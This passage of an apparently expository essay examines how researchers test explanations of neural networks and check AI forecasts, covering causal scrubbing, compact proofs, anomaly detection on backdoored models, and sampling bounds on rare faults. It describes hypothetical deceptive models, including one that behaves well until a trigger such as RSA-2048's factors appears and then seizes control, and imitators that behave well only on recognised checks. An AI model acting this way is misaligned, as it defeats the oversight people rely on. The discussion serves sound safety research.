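The simplest check applies the simulation test to one note at a time, with a neuron in place of the past cases. Researchers record the neuron's *activation*, the number it outputs, on a collection of inputs. A person or a language model then predicts the activations from only the note and the inputs. The score is usually the correlation between the predicted and recorded values, with 1 for a perfect match.

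In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the writing and testing of neuron descriptions. GPT-4 read passages along with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activations on other passages, and the description's score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. They did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Most descriptions scored poorly, and just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. Bills and colleagues warned that even a high-scoring description might fail on unfamiliar text, because it captures a correlation and not the mechanism.

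Later that year, Jing Huang and colleagues tested whether the neurons fired on the text these descriptions covered and not on other text, and whether changing a neuron's activation changed how the model processed the concept described. Even the descriptions with the highest GPT-4 scores had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model processed those concepts.

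In an invented example, a neuron outputs 1 for snow and 0 otherwise, and researchers test it on 1,000 photographs, 100 of huskies on snow and 900 of other dogs on grass. The description "husky" predicts the neuron's output perfectly and scores 1. In a second set of 1,000 photographs, 50 of the 100 huskies stand on grass and 50 of the 900 other dogs stand on snow, and the same description scores 0.44. The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of inputs, and researchers can only choose revealing ones if they already suspect that the neuron might detect snow.

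We could describe every neuron correctly and still not know how the neurons work together. For example, we could know which neurons detect ears, fur and snow without knowing which of them the last neuron uses.

### Replacing whatever should not matter

Researchers can test an account of how a network's parts work together by interfering with those parts. If the account is right, replacing whatever it treats as irrelevant should leave performance unchanged. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) made this a general procedure that scores a whole account with one number.

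The procedure takes a dataset, a diagram of the network's connected calculations, and a simpler diagram of the explanation, with each step of the explanation matched to a part of the network. For example, suppose a network receives three numbers and has to decide whether either of the first two is greater than 3. One possible explanation is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C doesn't matter.

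The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the account is right, we can run the network on one input and swap in A's activation from the other without hurting performance. We can also replace C's activation with one from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes every swap the account permits at the same time, choosing the replacements at random. It repeats this many times and averages the network's performance. A score of 100 per cent means the network performs as well as it did untouched, and 0 per cent means it does no better than if someone had shuffled the correct answers.

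Other researchers often set the activation of a part of the network to zero or to its average. Redwood Research prefers to replace it with a real activation from another input. The network may never normally produce a zero there, in which case any damage from zeroing is weak evidence that the part carried relevant information.

The researchers tried the method on a small network that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. Their account began with three *attention heads*, parts that gather information from different positions in the text. Two check that the string starts with an opening bracket and contains equal numbers of both kinds, and the third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. The researchers then added claims about how the heads get the information for these checks. The account kept 88 per cent of the network's performance with the added claims about the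 first two heads, 84 per cent with those about the third, and 72 per cent with both sets. The account was therefore partly wrong or incomplete, although it had seemed convincing before the test.

They also studied *induction*, in which a language model that has processed a word pair such as "Harry Potter" predicts "Potter" when "Harry" appears again. The usual simple account of how a two-layer model does this kept only 35 per cent of performance. A revised account, which let information flow along several more paths, kept 86 per cent.

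Some of that rise comes from making the account less restrictive, because each added path rules out some swaps. An account that treats every detail of every activation as important allows no swap that could lower the score, so it would score 100 per cent while explaining nothing. A score means little unless you also know how much the account leaves out.

A false explanation can also score well. Redwood Research points out that the method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset. If huskies and snow always go together in the photographs, the algorithm tests the snow detector labelled "husky" only by swapping its activation on one husky for its activation on another husky, also on snow. The network performs as well as before, so the false label gets a perfect score.

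A false pass can also occur when a network relies on a rule of thumb that sometimes fails, and other parts of the network suppress the rule when they detect a risk of failure. On inputs where the rule works, those parts only hurt performance. An account that ignores them lets the algorithm scramble them, which can improve performance and offset losses elsewhere. Redwood Research suggested letting an adversary add whatever detail changes the account's score the most, so that the account's supporters would have to mention every mechanism that matters.

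Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that the project's main contribution was its negative results, which persuaded the team to give up interpretability a few months later. He doubts that anybody has produced a very faithful account of a network larger than a toy, and thinks researchers should judge their methods by whether they help with a practical task. Another researcher replied that the method had worked reasonably well on small networks, and that an account of how one network does modular arithmetic had passed when tested with it. Both can be right, but Barnes's scheme needs faithful notes on large networks.

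### Shorter proofs for better accounts

Testing an explanation with random swaps gives an average over the swaps tried, while a proof covers every case. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) argues that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it performs well without trying every input.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small networks to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all, and the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of them on average. When the researchers looked inside, they found that a network attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of one in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 40 gets roughly twelve times as much attention as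 38.

To test an account like this, they write a program called a *verifier*. It takes the network's weights, uses the account to shorten the calculation, and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. Wherever the account leaves something unexplained, the verifier uses the worst case, so a false account can lower the bound but can't raise it above the network's true accuracy. They measure the length of a proof by the amount of calculation it takes.

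| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's three paths separately | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of attention | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same without one algebraic refinement | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

Splitting the network into its three paths cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers accuracy by less than five points. Ayonrinde and Jaburi value the method because it tests an account's accuracy and simplicity together. A more accurate account gives a tighter guarantee, and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. An account that just repeats the whole network therefore gains nothing, although it could gain under causal scrubbing.

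The last two rows of the table show why a weak guarantee is hard to interpret. Both rows use the same network and the same account of its attention, but a cleverer way of adding up two quantities doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

### An account that passed one test and failed another

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) compared proofs with interventions on a task for which earlier researchers had published conflicting accounts of how networks do it. The network receives two rearrangements of five objects and has to identify which of the 120 possible rearrangements has the same effect as doing one after the other.

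According to one published account, each neuron responds in the same way to every rearrangement in a certain family, such as those that move the second object to the fourth place. The researchers who proposed this account had intervened on the network and found results consistent with it. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which they knew the account could not hold, and the results pointed in the same direction. The tests would therefore have seemed to support the account whether or not it was true of the network being tested.

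Wu and colleagues then turned this account into a proof and applied it to 100 trained networks. All the networks were right on every input, but the proof guaranteed only that each had an accuracy of at least 0 per cent. The account was too vague about how the neurons combine, and assuming the worst case for everything it left open reduced the guaranteed accuracy to zero.

Their own account describes how the neurons combine. The verifier uses it to build an idealised copy of the network that follows the account exactly, and calculates the margin by which the right answer beats its rivals in the copy. It then calculates how far the real network could differ from the copy. If the margin is larger than that difference, the real network must also give the right answer. This method took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95 per cent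 accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks.

For roughly half of the networks, the guarantee was zero again. When the researchers inspected these, they found that many did work differently from the explanation, a difference nobody had noticed by looking at individual neurons. The average guarantee was 91.7 per cent among the 55 networks without such a difference, compared with 50.4 per cent for all 100.

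Wu and colleagues treat a tight guarantee as strong evidence for an account, but they don't treat a weak guarantee as strong evidence against one. The older account, for instance, included correct observations about the neurons that did not improve its guarantee.

### Why the proofs do not scale

All these networks are tiny, and the reason larger ones are difficult is a matter of simple arithmetic. Suppose an account describes each layer of a network with a small error $\delta$, and a layer can magnify an existing error by at most a factor $K$. After layer $l$, the worst possible error is

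$$\varepsilon_l = K\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta$$

With $K = 2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit on the error after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times the error in one layer. If the errors were independent and no layer magnified them, they would typically add up to about 0.03. The proof has to use 10.23 unless someone can show why the errors don't combine in the worst possible way, and often there may be no short explanation. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they approximated three small parts of their network separately. Each approximation was good, but the proof no longer gave a useful guarantee.

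*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to remove another obstacle, the need to write each proof by hand. A *crosscoder* is a second network trained to describe the first one's activations across many layers as combinations of a few features. A standard recipe can in principle turn any crosscoder into a proof, but so far the resulting guarantees are informative only for a single layer, not for a whole network.

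Much of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron, because the recipe treats them one at a time. The researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty for such overlaps, on a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. For each word, they then kept only the strongest feature at each neuron. In the middle layer, this kept 63 per cent of the performance that the complete crosscoder preserved, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder. The penalty therefore makes the features much easier to reason about separately. But even complete crosscoders lost a lot of information in the later layers. They preserved over 90 per cent of performance in the first layer and 13 per cent in the last.

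A successful proof would not show whether the network detects huskies or snow, because it covers only a specified set of inputs. If every husky in that set stands on snow, the proof would also succeed for a snow detector, and it would probably be short because white pixels are simple. The proof doesn't depend on what anyone wrote in the notes.

### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, supported the work on compact proofs but considers guarantees for large networks unworkable in the long run. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) illustrates the difficulty with the decimal digits of pi. The obvious estimate is that a tenth of them are zeros, but nobody can prove it, because that would require proving that the digits have no hidden pattern.

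A *heuristic explanation* treats the parts of a calculation as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relationship, and it gives a best estimate instead of a guarantee. Finding another relationship can overturn the estimate, but not a valid proof. For the network that finds the largest of four numbers, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven guarantees were.

ARC compares heuristic explanations by their total surprise, measured in bits. This is the surprise in the explanation itself, meaning how many coincidences it involves, plus the surprise that remains once you accept it. The total is close to the description length discussed earlier.

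ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values, and the task is to explain why.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
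| Also, every AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so noting that the last gate is an OR takes one bit and removes more than half of the surprise. Accounting for the pattern of NOT gates raises the expected share of TRUE outputs only from 75 to about 78 per cent, which barely offsets the 15 bits needed to describe the pattern. Adding the last observation shows that the two halves of the circuit always have opposite outputs, so one of them must be TRUE and the OR of both is always TRUE.

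Someone searching step by step could easily have given up at the third row, where 15 bits of work had achieved almost nothing. A low total also doesn't prove that no better explanation exists. ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. If a designer or a training process made about 23 bits of choices to get this result, there is no reason to expect an explanation with a lower total.

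### Noticing when the reason has changed

The other measures in effect assess how good an account is on the cases at hand, whereas ARC wants to use an account of past cases to judge a new case. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) gives the example of a diamond in a vault watched by cameras, and a network that predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will still be there, but the network predicts only pictures, and a thief could leave a convincing fake.

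ARC plans to start with past cases in which the diamond appeared on camera because it was in the vault, and to find an explanation of why the network's calculations produce this appearance. The explanation might be that the network represents a stable arrangement of atoms, which reflects light the same way from one moment to the next. When the network predicts that the diamond will appear on camera in a new case, an algorithm checks whether this explanation still accounts for the prediction. If a thief has replaced the diamond between two frames of video, the arrangement of atoms changes even though the predicted picture stays the same, so the explanation fails and the algorithm flags the case.

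*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is the search for mechanistic anomalies, which *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) defines as inputs on which a network seems to act reasonably but does so through unusual internal mechanisms. Looking strange is neither necessary nor sufficient for an input to be a mechanistic anomaly. *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on the method, describes one way to test for one. The explanation of past behaviour picks out certain features of the network's activations, such as the product of three of them. If those features are enough to predict the result on the new input, the network is behaving normally. If they aren't, it must have reached the result in some other way.

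The method is attractive because nobody needs to know the right answer in the new case. Christiano worried about this situation when he wrote about facts that people can't check. ARC also hopes to catch a network that predicts honestly only while somebody is checking. Its honest and dishonest answers might involve the same parts of the network, but different mechanisms would explain why they vary. If the method flagged a case, people could shut the system down and retrain it on that case. ARC concedes that this may be too late if even a temporary shutdown would cause a catastrophe.

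Whether a flag is useful depends on what the normal reason was. If a network has always answered "husky" because of snow, it will answer "husky" for a greyhound on snow for the same reason, and the algorithm won't flag the answer. The method can detect a change of reason, but not whether the original reason was a good one. ARC avoids this problem by assuming that in past cases, the appearance of a diamond was always due to a real diamond. Someone has to make sure this assumption holds, and the network also has to have learned to track the diamond instead of something that merely accompanied it.

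### What the detectors can do so far

Researchers usually test anomaly detection on *backdoors*. They train a network to behave normally unless its input contains a secret trigger, so they know exactly which inputs use the unusual mechanism. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) explains that backdoors stand in for deceptive reasoning because models that reason deceptively are hard to obtain, and that researchers hope the detectors will also work on problems that arise naturally.

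ARC also proposed small test worlds where both mechanisms are more natural. One uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, in which a small pattern called a glider moves diagonally. Two sensors sit at opposite ends of a diagonal. In every training example where the far sensor responds 200 steps after the near one, a single glider has travelled between them. The detector then has to recognise when two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors with the same delay.

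*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested many detectors on language models that researchers had deliberately given odd habits. The detectors compared the models' internal features in new situations with those from training. They separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks but not on others. These detectors look for unusual activations without using an explanation of the normal ones, so the results are only indirect evidence about ARC's plan.

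One difficulty is deciding what counts as a single mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that anomaly detection depends mainly on better ways of splitting a network into parts. Current methods identify which features are active on an input, but not which mechanisms in the weights are active. However, detecting anomalies doesn't require a detailed description of each mechanism.

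ARC has since moved further from explanations that people can read. *Competing with sampling* says an explanation could be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to a person, because an algorithm will use it. The algorithm should estimate a network's average behaviour at least as well as running the network on random inputs does, and ARC conjectures that this is always possible in principle. *Low probability estimation* reports that methods that look inside a network beat simple random sampling at estimating the chance of rare outputs. ARC then turned to simpler networks with random, untrained weights, which shows how far the theory is from a commercial language model. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's returning executive director calls the whole plan an ambitious bet.

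If nobody reads an explanation, no human can judge how plausible it is, so ARC needs a substitute, such as the count of surprise. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* questions whether any such substitute would lead the search to explain the right things. An explanation has limited room, and a network's hidden plan to misbehave later may contribute nothing to its performance on past cases. The search would somehow have to include that plan while leaving out the many other details that contribute nothing. A researcher who had returned to ARC replied that it had much clearer answers to most of these questions in 2026 than a year earlier, but was unsure whether the critic would find them more comforting.

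## What random checks of the predictions establish

Whether the explanation is a text or a network with notes, people use it to answer only a small sample of the new cases. The imitator answers the rest, perhaps millions. Engineers can check the imitator's work because the evaluator can still use $Z$ to answer any of those cases herself. They draw new cases at random, leaving out the ones the imitator trained on, ask the evaluator to answer them using $Z$, and count how often her answer differs from the imitator's.

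Two dog breeds mismatch if the labels differ, but for probabilities the engineers have to set a tolerance in advance, such as ten percentage points. They should also give some cases to two evaluators with the same explanation, to measure how often people disagree. If the two disagree on 4 per cent of cases, the imitator should not be expected to disagree with an evaluator much less often than that.

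### Matching the evaluator and being right

These checks measure whether the imitator gives the evaluator's answers, not whether those answers are true. If $Z$ contains the snow rule, for example, the evaluator and a well-trained imitator will both mislabel every husky on grass, and the checks will find no mismatches.

If the evaluator is wrong on a fraction $e$ of the new cases, and the imitator differs from her on a fraction $m$, then

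$$|e - m| \;\le\; \text{imitator's error rate} \;\le\; e + m$$

If $e$ is 30 per cent and $m$ is 1 per cent, the imitator is wrong on 29 to 31 per cent of cases. More checks improve the estimate of $m$ but give no information about $e$. Estimating $e$ requires finding out what really happened, and even that does not settle whether the explanation will hold in the future.

### What 300 matching answers show

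If the true mismatch rate is $p$, the chance of finding no mismatch in $n$ random checks is $(1-p)^n$. For a rate of 1 per cent and 300 checks, this is $0.99^{300}$, or about 0.049. So an imitator with a mismatch rate of 1 per cent or more would pass all 300 checks less than 5 per cent of the time. If an imitator does pass them all, statisticians say that its mismatch rate is below about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. For $n$ checks without a mismatch, this upper limit is approximately $3/n$.

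| Checks without a mismatch | Limit on the mismatch rate | Mismatches this allows in a million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The limit is the same for a pool of a hundred thousand new cases as for a pool of a billion, so checking a larger pool takes no more work. It also doesn't depend on how the imitator works or what it was trained on. The checks are still useful if they find a few mismatches. Three in 300 checks, for example, would put the limit at about 2.6 per cent.

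However, "95 per cent confidence" doesn't mean a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below the limit. That probability depends on a prior, just as the probability of an explanation does. Suppose an engineer thinks the imitator either never mismatches or does so 1 per cent of the time. If she initially considers these equally likely, she should be about 95 per cent sure after 300 clean checks that it never mismatches. If she was initially 99 per cent sure that it mismatches 1 per cent of the time, she should still be about 83 per cent sure of that after the same checks.

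Engineers can also spoil the result by retraining the imitator until it passes, as they can with the simulation test. If they try 20 imitators that each mismatch 1 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one passes all 300 checks is 63 per cent.

### A fault too rare to show up

Christiano had said that neural networks are fine when engineers can draw as many random samples as they want from the new cases. In the comments on *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, asked whether that was true. He imagined a network that trains on $N$ human answers and then answers $10N$ more questions from the same pool. The network can't tell training from use, but it could give a catastrophic answer with probability $1/(10N)$ each time. It would then probably give none in training, but one on average in use. The same arithmetic applies if $N$ is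 the number of random checks.

The chance that such a fault never appears in $N$ checks is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10N}\right)^{N} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$$

and the chance that it appears at least once in the next $10N$ answers is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10N}\right)^{10N} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.63$$

Both happen with probability 0.57. The fault Kokotajlo describes isn't the worst one for 1,000 checks and 10,000 later answers, as the following table shows.

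| Fault strikes once in | Escapes the checks | Strikes later | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 answers | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 |
| 1,000 answers | 0.37 | over 0.999 | 0.37 |
| 4,000 answers | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 answers | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 100,000 answers | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

More checks help, but showing that a catastrophe is unlikely takes too many to be practical. Suppose engineers want clean checks to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next $M$ answers is below 5 per cent. The fault rate must then be below about $0.05/M$, and by the $3/n$ rule they need about $60M$ clean checks. People would have to answer sixty questions for every one they leave to the imitator, which is about sixty times as much work as answering those $M$ questions themselves.

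Christiano agreed that random samples only give a bound on average quality, and that something else must handle failures too rare to appear in training. He said his remark about neural networks had glossed over these issues. But he thought the scheme still achieved something, because without it "you weren't even in the game". If nobody knows whether a given forecast is good or bad, people can't recognise a failure even when they examine it. With $Z$, they have a standard for judging the forecast on every question. He wrote that the aim was to reduce the difficulty to "only a robustness problem", the ordinary problem of making a network behave as intended on every input.

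Hubinger sided with Kokotajlo. He thought random samples help a lot, but that with a finite number of them a deceptive network could still misbehave some percentage of the time. This is compatible with Christiano's position, since Christiano never claimed to have removed the robustness problem. When another reader asked whether an image classifier trained by the scheme would still be vulnerable to *adversarial examples* (pictures altered slightly to make a network mislabel them), Christiano said yes. He pointed out that the network would only be learning to reproduce a person's judgements, which existing image classifiers already do.

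### When an average is good enough

How much a rare fault matters depends on the damage one answer can do. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes low-stakes situations, where no single action is catastrophic and the goal is good average performance, from high-stakes ones, where a single action can be catastrophic and worst-case performance is what matters. A photo library that mislabels one dog in a hundred is a nuisance, but a system that gives a power grid one disastrous instruction in a hundred thousand is unacceptable, even though its average score is far better.

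In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano argues that good average performance is enough when stakes are low, because people can keep collecting data on the decisions that come up and retraining the system on them. The system may get worse for a while as the world changes, but retraining will correct it before anything irreversible happens. This requires that no AI system can quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources. Random checks suit this case because they measure average performance and engineers can repeat them as the questions change.

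The low-stakes assumption isolates an easier problem, and nobody should expect it to hold everywhere. A forecast can also change between low-stakes and high-stakes without any change in the imitator. An unemployment forecast is low-stakes if one analyst reads it, but may be high-stakes if a central bank acts on it automatically.

### Looking for failures that sampling would miss

For high-stakes uses, researchers deliberately look for failures. In *adversarial training*, a person or another network searches for inputs that make the system fail, and engineers train the system on those inputs. This requires a judge who can recognise a failure, and the evaluator with $Z$ can.

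It is hard to know when to stop searching for failures. Christiano once supposed, for the sake of argument, that finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. A search ten times as long would then find only three or four more failures, and others would keep turning up in the world, which is far larger than any training procedure. He also hoped to limit the task to failures in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal. He thought it might be possible to rule these out even in the worst case, and they worried him more than failures in which the system is merely confused by something new.

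Another approach is to get more information from each check. A single answer shows only whether a fault occurred, but the probability that a model gives a bad answer to a particular question can be measured before it gives one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured this probability for many attempts to get dangerous chemical and biological instructions out of language models. They then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to estimate the highest in a much larger set of attempts.

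Their method assumes that $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the worst question gets a bad answer, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose $p$ is one in a million for the worst question in a typical hundred, and one in 10,000 for the worst in a thousand. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third twice more, $p$ is about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 questions and one in 60 for the worst of 100,000. Testers could therefore expect bad answers in a large deployment even after seeing none in a small test.

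Forecasts of the risk at 90,000 questions, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes and four models, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close, and the method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions, instead of the worst ten, underestimated it 72 per cent of the time.

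This method is useful against the simplest form of Kokotajlo's fault, in which every question carries the same small chance of a catastrophic answer. A tester who can read the network's probabilities may see that chance before a catastrophic answer occurs. The method is much less useful if the fault depends on a rare feature of the question, because if no test question has that feature, the ten highest probabilities won't reflect it. Jones, Tong and colleagues also assume that the test questions and the later ones come from the same pool.

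The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating a network's failure rate from its internal structure, because even billions of samples may contain no failure. Suppose a catastrophic action requires twenty internal features to be active at once, and each is active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the chance is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$, which is too small to confirm by sampling. But if they are always active together, the chance is one in a hundred. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on getting such relationships right. At the time of writing, ARC's experiments had not beaten *importance sampling*, a standard technique that draws more of the inputs likely to cause failures and then corrects for this.

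### Is this just a validation set?

Barnes had described the scheme as one that uses machine learning only on i.i.d. tasks. Hubinger thought this was the wrong way to explain its benefit. In his response to Christiano's proposal, he argued that the data can never be fully i.i.d., because the network trains on some cases and people rely on it for others, and the network may be able to detect this difference even if there is no other.

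The usual example is RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A network could behave well on every input until one contains the factors of RSA-2048. No input from the training period would contain them, so their appearance would show that time has passed.

Hubinger considers the scheme special for its *verifiability*. For any new question, people can ask the evaluator with $Z$ and compare its answer with the network's. Some related schemes cannot be checked this way, because the correct answer comes either from a calculation too large to run or from a person who relies on the model being tested. He argued that if people decide at random when to check, they get a representative sample of the network's behaviour on new cases, whatever it trained on.

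Shah doubted that this was a new idea, and asked Hubinger how verifiability would help in a hypothetical case. The past data are daily counts of new COVID infections over two weeks, and the task is to predict the next two weeks. The search settles on exponential growth of 10 per cent a day. The imitator learns to apply this formula as long as RSA-2048 is unfactored, and otherwise to predict a billion infections so that everyone stays at home while it takes over.

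Hubinger answered that people would be checking predictions at random instead of trusting them because the data are supposedly i.i.d. Shah asked how this differed from testing the network on a *validation set*, the held-back cases that engineers use to measure performance. Hubinger replied that the checks work even if the training data differ detectably from the cases in use. Shah agreed, but said that this amounts to splitting the new cases at random into a part to check and a part to predict, and then applying the standard theorem for i.i.d. samples. He didn't want new jargon for it. (*Notes on Learning the Prior* also uses the ordinary term, calling the random sample of new cases that people label "a kind of 'validation set'".)

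Shah and Hubinger eventually agreed in substance that training data that match the validation data help the network perform well, and that validation data that match the cases in use make the measured performance trustworthy. Shah described this as a difference between capabilities and safety, and Hubinger accepted that. A network trained on poor data will do badly in the checks and nobody has to deploy it, but a bad network can look good if the checked cases are unrepresentative.

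Shah seems right that the statistics are ordinary. The scheme's contribution is a standard for validating forecasts about next year before the outcomes exist. An engineer can check the forecasts today against the answers the evaluator gives with $Z$, though those answers are only as good as $Z$.

### Checking an answer after reading it

Hubinger also noted that working out the evaluator's answer from scratch may take a long debate if $Z$ is the size of a library. It could take much less work to show her the imitator's answer with a justification and ask whether she would have reached the same answer. He thought a justification that convinced her of this would be as good as comparing the two answers directly.

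Shah objected that this seems to assume that if a person is convinced of something, it is true. Hubinger shared the concern but pointed out that debate already relies on the same assumption. He suggested training the imitator through debate, then running full debates on randomly chosen cases during use. This would still give only an average-case guarantee.

The study by Kim and colleagues, in which people usually accepted an AI system's wrong answers to difficult questions, lends some support to Shah's doubt. Suppose an imitator differs from the evaluator on 5 per cent of cases, and she accepts 80 per cent of the differing answers when she reads them before answering herself. The measured mismatch rate will then be only 1 per cent. Checking more cases won't correct this, because the extra checks have the same bias.

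Engineers can measure the bias by having evaluators answer a few hundred cases before seeing the imitator's answers, then comparing the mismatch rate with the rate from the easier method. If the two rates are close, the easier method is probably safe for similar questions.

### Answers that nobody will check

The sampling bound assumes that the imitator behaves the same way whether or not somebody checks the answer. An imitator that can tell which cases will be checked can answer those as the evaluator would and answer the rest differently. The bound would then fail, because no number of clean checks would give any information about the unchecked answers.

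Random checks set a weaker limit on a model's mismatch rate if the model can recognise some of them as checks. If it recognises a fraction $r$ of them, behaves well on those, and never mistakes an ordinary case for a check, its mismatch rate in ordinary use can be up to $1/(1-r)$ times the limit from the checks. For example, 300 checks with no mismatches give a limit of 1 per cent, but this rises to 10 per cent if the model recognises nine checks in ten. If it recognises ninety-nine in a hundred, the checks set practically no limit.

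Language models sometimes recognise tests. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a September 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, evaluation awareness reportedly rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent in a single experimental run. But a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it. Artificial test scenarios should also be easier to recognise than random checks, which use the same questions the imitator answers every day.

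The best protection is to choose the cases *after* the imitator has answered them. Then its answer can't depend on the choice unless it can predict how people will choose. Shah noted that a model might predict an ordinary pseudorandom number generator, which produces its numbers by a fixed calculation, but Hubinger didn't think true randomness would be hard to get. The checks also have to continue for as long as people use the imitator. If they stop after a trial month, the imitator could tell from the date alone that its answers will no longer be checked.

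Random checks made after the answers are released give an unbiased estimate of average performance over the period they cover, but someone may act on a catastrophic answer before the evaluator looks at it. For high-stakes questions, people would have to hold back every answer until they had decided whether to check it and had finished any check. Even then, the answers they didn't select would go out unexamined.

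## When an explanation of the past holds for the future

Random checks can establish that an imitator follows the evaluator, but not that next month will resemble last month. In Shah's epidemic example, two weeks of daily infections fit the rule that cases grow by about 10 per cent a day, which makes them $e^{0.1t}$ times the starting number after $t$ days. Suppose somebody proposes a rival rule, in which growth slows and daily cases level off at ten times the starting number:

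$$\frac{10}{1 + 9e^{-0.13t}}$$

| Day | Steady growth | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 14 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 21 | 8.2 | 6.3 |
| 28 | 16.4 | 8.1 |

In the first two weeks, the rules' predictions never differ by more than 7.5 per cent. If each daily count is typically off by 10 per cent, the counts up to day 14 favour the true rule by about 1.9 nats on average, or odds of 7 to 1. That is weak evidence, and it gets weaker if the rules are adjustable. If cases are really levelling off but the steady-growth rule can start from a slightly higher number, the advantage shrinks to 0.4 nats, or about 1.5 to 1. A single count on day 21 would add another 3.4 nats, but a hospital that has to hire nurses needs the forecast on day 14.

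We can't settle the matter from the case counts by then, but an explanation of why cases grow suggests what else to measure. Suppose infected people infect others after about five days. At 10 per cent growth a day, each of them infects $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, other people. Under steady growth this number stays at 1.65. It has to fall to one for daily cases to level off, perhaps because people meet each other less as cases rise. If so, they should already have cut their contacts by about 18 per cent between day 0 and day 14, which a survey or phone-location data could reveal.

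Reported cases would also level off if laboratories could test only so many people a day. They would follow the second rule while infections kept rising. The formula would forecast reported cases correctly, but anyone who used it to plan hospital beds would plan for far too few.

### Two laws and one orbit

Sometimes two explanations fit even a perfect and endless record equally well. In *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, Yuan and Liu (2026) imagine an object circling a fixed centre under one of two laws. The pull towards the centre either weakens with the square of the distance, like gravity, or grows in proportion to the distance, like the pull of a spring. If both laws give the same pull at distance 1, an object circling at that distance moves in exactly the same way under either.

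Starting the object differently can help tell the two laws apart, whereas observing ten more circular orbits would not. If the object is released from rest at distance 2, the pull on it is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. After 0.4 units of time, the two predicted distances differ by about 0.14. With a typical measurement error of 0.1, one release identifies the right law about 75 per cent of the time, and ten releases about 98.5 per cent of the time.

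Yuan and Liu prove, for a broad class of systems, that experimenters can recover the law to any accuracy exactly when, for every pair of candidate laws, some available experiment can distinguish them. They also show how much experimentation this takes if experimenters cannot guess the form of the law and assume only that it varies smoothly. For an object moving in a plane, whose state is two coordinates of position and two of velocity, halving the squared error in the law takes about 16 times as much experimentation in the worst case. A good guess at the form of the law can make most of that experimentation unnecessary.

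An uncalibrated sensor causes another ambiguity. A larger system measured with a less sensitive sensor can give the same readings as a smaller system measured with a more sensitive one, and only measuring something already known can distinguish them. Epidemic counts have this problem when the share of infections that get tested is unknown. Testing a random sample of the population would determine that share.

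### Relations that survive a change of setting

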